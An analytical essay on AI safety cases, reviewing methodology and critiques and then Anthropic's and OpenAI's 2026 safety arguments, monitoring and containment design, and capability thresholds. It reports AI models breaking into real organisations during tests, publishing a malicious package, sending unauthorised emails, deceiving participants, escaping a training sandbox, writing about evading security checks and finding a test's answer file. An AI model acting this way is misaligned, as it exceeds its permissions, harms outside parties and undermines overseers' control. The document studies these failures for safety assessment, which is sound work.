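Lee and colleagues try to keep the discipline of the older method without assuming a full specification. They sort claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, including test results, interpretability findings, expert judgement and records of use. The types can overlap. They also offer templates for recurring problems, two of which go well beyond classical practice.

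Engineers usually list the hazards before they test for them, but an AI developer may learn of a hazard only when a test reveals an unexpected ability. Lee and colleagues therefore let test results change the claims in a safety case. A developer could abuse this by narrowing its claim until it fits the results, for example from "M cannot break into computers" to "M cannot break into computers that run these five programs". A reviewer who saw only the final version would not know how much the developer had narrowed the claim. Lee and colleagues propose a registry that keeps each approved version, which would help if it also recorded the claims that developers had abandoned.

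The other is about comparing a system with a baseline when a task has no agreed right answers. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an AI system helps a government assess tenders, and an evaluator could check whether it makes more serious mistakes than the staff who did the work before. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the argument less deductive, and that many of the existing systems used as baselines were never formally certified.

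A comparison also cannot show that a risk is below a fixed limit unless someone knows the baseline's risk. Small differences can add up when each version is compared only with the last. If testers cannot detect an increase in risk of less than 5 per cent, ten successive versions could each pass with an increase of almost 5 per cent, leaving the risk about 63 per cent higher than at the start. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this.

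### Doubts about safety cases themselves

In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. Feakins and colleagues take the term "paper safety" from this review to describe safety cases that merely confirm what everyone already believes. They propose basing the argument on proper risk management. That would help, but the Nimrod's safety case included a hazard analysis and still missed the danger, so reviewers also have to check the quality of the analysis. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", but British defence authorities considered and rejected the idea.

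Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, warned in 2011 that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will tend to notice evidence that it is. Habli and colleagues accept that this confirmation bias is a credible risk, but they reject other criticisms of safety cases for wrongly assuming that engineers write them only at the end of development. The York group itself says this assumption is often correct in AI, so those criticisms may apply there even if they fail elsewhere. The usual remedy for bias is independent review by people who try to refute the argument, as the reviewers of DeepMind's case did. This helps only if the reviewers have enough access and the developer has to answer them.

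Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a similar objection about AI. He thinks that writing safety cases would damage researchers' judgement, and would prefer companies to publish reports on the risks they find. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already includes evidence about risk gathered throughout development. But someone writing a risk report can conclude that the risk is high, whereas someone writing a safety case has failed if they reach that conclusion.

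People who work on AI safety cases disagree about how much good they will do. Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Working on safety cases made him consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to matter in use. If a model fails once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 will probably miss the failure, but 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 failures a day. He also thinks publishing a safety case is currently more work than it is worth. Sceptics expect little effect on companies, especially the least responsible. Supporters reply that the developer wants to release the system and should therefore have to explain why it is safe enough.

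Greenblatt also doubts that companies could produce a convincing safety case for AI that outperforms the best human experts. He puts their chance of success below 20 per cent if such AI arrives within four years. As an example of a strict standard, he considers a limit of 0.25 per cent on the total existential risk from one company. Even if good evidence lowered the probability of scheming to 3 per cent, the company would still have to reduce the risk by a factor of about 12. It would also have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments. He doesn't expect a company that cannot meet the standard to stop for years on its own.

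One reply is that a failed attempt at a safety case would still be informative, because it would show that nobody had established the system was safe. A regulator could then refuse permission, as nuclear regulators can. Without a regulator, the company could go ahead anyway, and Greenblatt's risk reports would then provide much the same information with less temptation to reach a favourable conclusion.

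### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Habli and colleagues support safety cases but call the evidence for their value "poor". The main study of whether safety cases are effective relied on existing literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Reports from large projects that used safety cases are little more than detailed anecdotes, and the projects differ too much to compare. Practitioners' confidence in safety cases is also weak evidence, since the people who prepared the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft were wrongly confident that it was safe.

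Better evidence would be hard to collect because major accidents are rare. Suppose an industry averages one every ten years, and safety cases halve the rate. Over 30 years, the industry would average 1.5 accidents instead of three. But even if safety cases had no effect, there would be about a 20 per cent chance of seeing no more than one accident in that time. Researchers also can't ask a company to build the same plant twice, once with a safety case and once without.

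Other safety methods have the same problem, so Habli and colleagues would rather ask whether, and in what circumstances, safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed rules for each industry. They want researchers to propose rival theories of how safety cases change what engineers do, including unfavourable ones, and to test them by observing engineers at work. For example, writing a safety case may help engineers understand their system better. If that is the main benefit, a company could lose it by automating the work. Lee and colleagues propose software that would update the safety case automatically after each test, which would help keep it current but might mean that nobody has thought the argument through.

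## Developers' safety arguments of 2026 and the incidents that tested them

Major accidents are too rare to show whether safety cases work in general, but one smaller incident can show that a premise of a particular case is false. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety arguments about their most capable AI models, and models from both companies broke into other organisations' computers. Whether a break-in counts against an argument depends on what the developer claimed, which models the claim covered and what the developer assumed.

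### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

Anthropic first tried this kind of argument in 2025, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic concluded that the "sabotage risk" was very low but not negligible. This is the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by planting a hidden flaw in its successor's code. Anthropic also specified a range of future models that the conclusion would cover.

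In February 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* starts its argument about the model itself from three claims. The last column of the table lists possible evidence against each claim.

| Claim | Support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous hidden goal was unlikely from the start | Experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty researchers have had in producing subtly misaligned models on purpose | A closely related model that turns out to have such a goal |
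| The alignment assessment found no such goal | Tests before release, and little sign that training had taught the model to pass them | The same harmful aim appearing in several unrelated settings |
| The model could not have undermined the assessment | Its unreliability on complex tasks, and an analysis of evaluation awareness and of how realistic the tests were | Good behaviour that disappears when the model no longer recognises a test |

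The claims can be combined as in a probability calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance before any testing that a model has a dangerous goal, and that the assessment would find such a goal 80 per cent of the time. A clean result then lowers the probability to about 1 per cent. But if there is an even chance that a model with such a goal could fool the assessors completely, a clean result lowers it only to about 3 per cent.

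Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro was meant to hold whatever the model's goals were. Anthropic's argument is mostly about the model's goals, and relies on inability only to show that the model could not undermine the assessment. That is a more limited claim than an inability to do severe harm, but the inability will not last, because each new model is more reliable on complex tasks than the one before.

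Anthropic's wider risk report of the same month numbers eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, including sabotage of research at other AI developers and sabotage of decisions in major governments, and adds a part on further pathways. It treats some variants separately, such as a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests. This is sensible, because training that makes a model refuse less could also change its other behavior.

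### METR's agreement and its reasons

METR reviewed the argument in March 2026, using an unredacted copy. It reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and recommends reading its review of the earlier one because that was the report as METR first received it (METR, 2026). METR published both reviews, each with an appendix on the differences, which lets readers see what Anthropic changed.

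METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but considered several of the supporting claims weak. METR's own confidence came partly from the weeks that Opus 4.6 had already been in public use without a major incident.

METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly for a reason of its own. This is legitimate, because a conclusion can be true even if some of the arguments for it are poor. But a few weeks without a major incident are much better evidence against frequent failures than against rare ones. A model that would cause one major incident a year on average has a 91 per cent chance of causing none in any five weeks. Quiet weeks are also weak evidence against sabotage that nobody notices until later, such as a flaw in a successor's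 code.

In May, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's February risk report, on whether AI models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. The evidence included a survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The reviewers also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, with some of the same dangers, before automating it completely. This resembles the objection to DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. In both cases, the developer may have ruled out a condition that the harm did not require.

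The updated review also notes that Anthropic made its claims only for Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. A safety case can thus stay correct while the developer moves on to models it does not cover.

Reviewers also have to rely on what the developer tells them. After the 2025 pilot, METR acknowledged that it had assumed that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and that its methods would not be reliable if a developer set out to mislead it.

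### What the July disclosures refuted

At the end of July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, which went back to April. Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

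These break-ins do not contradict the conclusion about Opus 4.6. Anthropic had said that the model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, not that it would never exceed its instructions. The February report recorded unauthorised actions by Opus 4.6, so the conclusion already allowed for behaviour of this sort. According to NDTV, the model sent emails without permission and, when testers pushed it to pursue a narrow goal, deceived other participants. Breaking into a company is more serious than sending an unauthorised email, but much less serious than a catastrophe.

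The break-ins are also outside the report's scope, because they involved other models. But Anthropic's argument for Opus 4.6 relied partly on experience with earlier models. If Claude models' good behaviour is evidence about their successors, their bad behaviour is too, so the argument for any model released after July should start from a less favourable expectation of how it will behave.

In these tests, the evaluation itself was the hazard. Safety cases usually present evaluations as evidence, and readers naturally assume that they are isolated from the outside world. The incidents undermine that assumption more than any other. A developer that analyses only the risks of using a model, and not those of testing it, has an incomplete list of hazards, however good its evidence about the rest.

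The incidents also weaken arguments that rely on the absence of major incidents, because that absence means only that people outside the company know of none. METR's review came before the first of these incidents, so it did not miss any of them. But nearly four months passed between the start of the period and the disclosure, and in June the public record contained no sign of the break-ins.

Why the models did it also matters. If they mistook the real organisations for part of the exercise, they were not pursuing a hidden goal, and the claim about goals would still stand. If they realised that the targets were real and carried on, the incidents would be evidence about their propensities, as the Hugging Face transcripts are for OpenAI's agents.

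Anthropic later described the risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and as "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. The ratings are compatible because they concern different models, and a developer that raises its estimate is at least not defending its conclusion regardless of the evidence. But the change is hard to interpret without numbers. An increase from one in a million to two in a million would be small, and an increase from one in a million to one in a thousand would be enormous, yet either might move a risk from "very low" to "low". Without numbers, it is also unclear what would show that a rating was wrong. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against "very low", but it should be possible to refute a safety case long before one happens. Anthropic could make its argument easier to test by saying in advance how often it expects a model to attempt unauthorised actions during internal use, and how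 serious it expects them to be.

### What OpenAI's guidelines require

OpenAI published its guidelines on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

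A detailed account by 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes what the document must cover. Put as premises of an argument, its main parts are these.

- Alignment: the training tasks and graders do not reward misbehaviour. People and AI agents check the tasks for flaws, and the team tracks whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- Containment: a model that misbehaves cannot get out of its isolated environment, or sandbox. The team has to keep attacking the sandbox to find gaps.
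- Monitoring: if a model does misbehave, people will find out in time to stop it. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

Another member of staff then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case next, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Auditors must have enough access to verify the case's claims.

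The dissent resembles the work of the outside reviewers who tried to refute DeepMind's case, and the veto lets one unconvinced person stop a run. But everyone who writes, criticises or approves the case works for OpenAI. A dissenter may find it hard to tell colleagues that months of their work should stop, and a chief scientist has his own reasons to want the run to go ahead.

The guidelines also require OpenAI to be ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem that might invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw. Such a problem, which Assurance 2.0 would call an open defeater, is enough reason to pause without waiting for harm or for proof that the argument is wrong.

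OpenAI calls the full standard an "aspirational north star". It reasons that each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Evidence from one model may therefore not carry over to the next. Good practices alone would not meet the definition of a safety case that Feakins and colleagues use, which also requires an argument that those practices reduce the risk far enough.

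A commentator in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about listing risks one by one, because a list omits whatever its writers did not think of. He also wants OpenAI to count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if something prevents it or the model gives up. This is a good suggestion, because a blocked escape shows that containment worked but is also evidence against the premise that the model is aligned. A company that recorded only successful escapes would miss this evidence whenever its sandboxes held.

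By November the term "safety case" was being used less tentatively. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. During research OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. As models gain access to more systems, it has to rely more on alignment. Finding that a model deceives its users, for instance, could therefore be tolerable in a sealed training run but invalidate the case for releasing the model.

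### The September escape

Eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines, an incident tested its premises. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

The containment premise was false, but the monitoring premise held up better. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a staff member began investigating the alert three minutes later. An argument that relied on containment alone would have given OpenAI no reason to expect to notice the breach.

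During the pause, OpenAI changed the system so that its safety argument could rest on a stronger premise. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on 1 October with stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. This is the same kind of repair as changing model M's service so that users cannot connect tools to it. It replaces a claim about what a model will try to do with a claim about how computers are connected, which is easier to check, though still not easy. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that OpenAI had kept some connections for purposes such as logging, and that its own test agents found ways to use most of them to reach the internet to some extent. The premise had failed again, but this time OpenAI's tests showed it before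 a model in training did. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws.

### Why a replay proves less than a prediction

OpenAI also tested its new monitoring system by replaying the agents' recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' escape from their sandbox. In the actual attack in July, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after escaping.

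Monitoring prevents harm only if

time to alert + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule from August that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In November OpenAI said that it could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. Adding the time the alert took in the replay brings the total response time to about an hour, so this system would have stopped the July attack long before it reached Hugging Face. It would be too slow for an agent that needed only 40 minutes.

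The August rules also included a target of 30 minutes for alerts, but that target runs from when the system first picks up a concern, whereas the 30 minutes in the replay run from the escape. The replay therefore does not confirm a prediction by OpenAI.

The main weakness of the replay is that OpenAI built the expanded system after the attack, and partly because of it. Philosophers of science distinguish predicting a result from adjusting a theory to fit a result already known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good monitoring system catches 90 per cent of new kinds of escape, a poor one catches 30 per cent, and OpenAI's system is equally likely to be either. Catching a new kind of escape would raise the probability that the system is good from 50 to 75 per cent. Catching the July escape in a replay would leave that probability at 50 per cent if the designers would have kept working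 on any system until it caught that escape, because a poor system would have passed too.

This is the extreme case. If the designers did not use the July records, the replay would be much stronger evidence, since the system could easily have failed. It would still be a limited test, because recorded agents cannot react to the monitoring. The agents in July wrote about how to get past automatic security checks, and live agents that knew of the new monitoring might have behaved differently. A successful replay also does not show how often the system raises false alarms. A system that raised an alert every ten minutes, whatever the agents were doing, would have caught the attack even sooner, but its users would soon have started ignoring its alerts.

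OpenAI was right to run the replay. If the monitoring system had missed an attack its designers had already studied, that would have been strong evidence that it was not ready for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI could learn more by freezing the system's settings and then replaying incidents the designers have never seen, such as the transcripts of Anthropic's break-ins, mixed with many ordinary runs.

The September escape is better evidence for monitoring, because the model found a route that nobody at OpenAI had planned for and the system had to catch it live. But it is only one case, and OpenAI might not know about escapes the system missed, so the escapes it caught don't show what share it catches. To measure that share, OpenAI would have to plant escapes itself. If the system caught 20 out of 20 planted escapes, OpenAI could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 86 per cent of escapes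 like those, though real escapes might differ.

Outsiders may soon provide some evidence of their own. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations, whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims that a team of six from Apollo will test over four months:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
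- Strong evaluations do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

One clear episode would refute the claim about internal use. But finding none supports that claim only if the reasoning would have been detectable, so the last claim needs the most support. Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi thinks the assessors are well chosen, but objects that they will not have the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

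### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed extending this kind of argument to the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise as safety techniques improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as calling this a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

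One of those details is how to measure capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came i-th, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ ).

Lower perplexity is better. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens of a three-token text, its perplexity is 4, meaning its average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity needs no human graders, and an agent can't improve it by finding the answer file the way GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. But a developer could lower it by training on the test text.

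OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One reason is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a whole text the same probability, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of about 5.7, although both predict the text equally well. Developers could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on a text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

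The other, more serious problem is that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model just below a threshold far better at long tasks, and its perplexity might hardly change. The model would then be more dangerous but still below the threshold. OpenAI wrote its September guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage, so the proposed measure is weakest where the company saw the greatest need for a safety case.

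OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". This comparison is open to the same objection as giving human tests to AI models, that a score which indicates a broad ability in people may not indicate it in a model. To serve as a threshold, though, perplexity only has to track whatever makes a model hard to control, whether or not it measures intelligence. OpenAI could support that claim with data on its own models. It has published its perplexity figures over time as a first step, but InfoCom notes that they come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them.

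For the first threshold, OpenAI wants developers to show that they can monitor their models, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. A developer would therefore need evidence that its monitoring catches misbehaviour it was not designed around, and replaying an old incident would not be enough. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay that Pachocki published on 22 November, asking developers to agree on the necessary improvements in monitoring before anyone crosses a threshold. If the requirements were fixed in advance, each new model would test a prediction, and a developer whose monitoring fell short could not redefine what counted as sufficient. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the requirements and what part governments would play.
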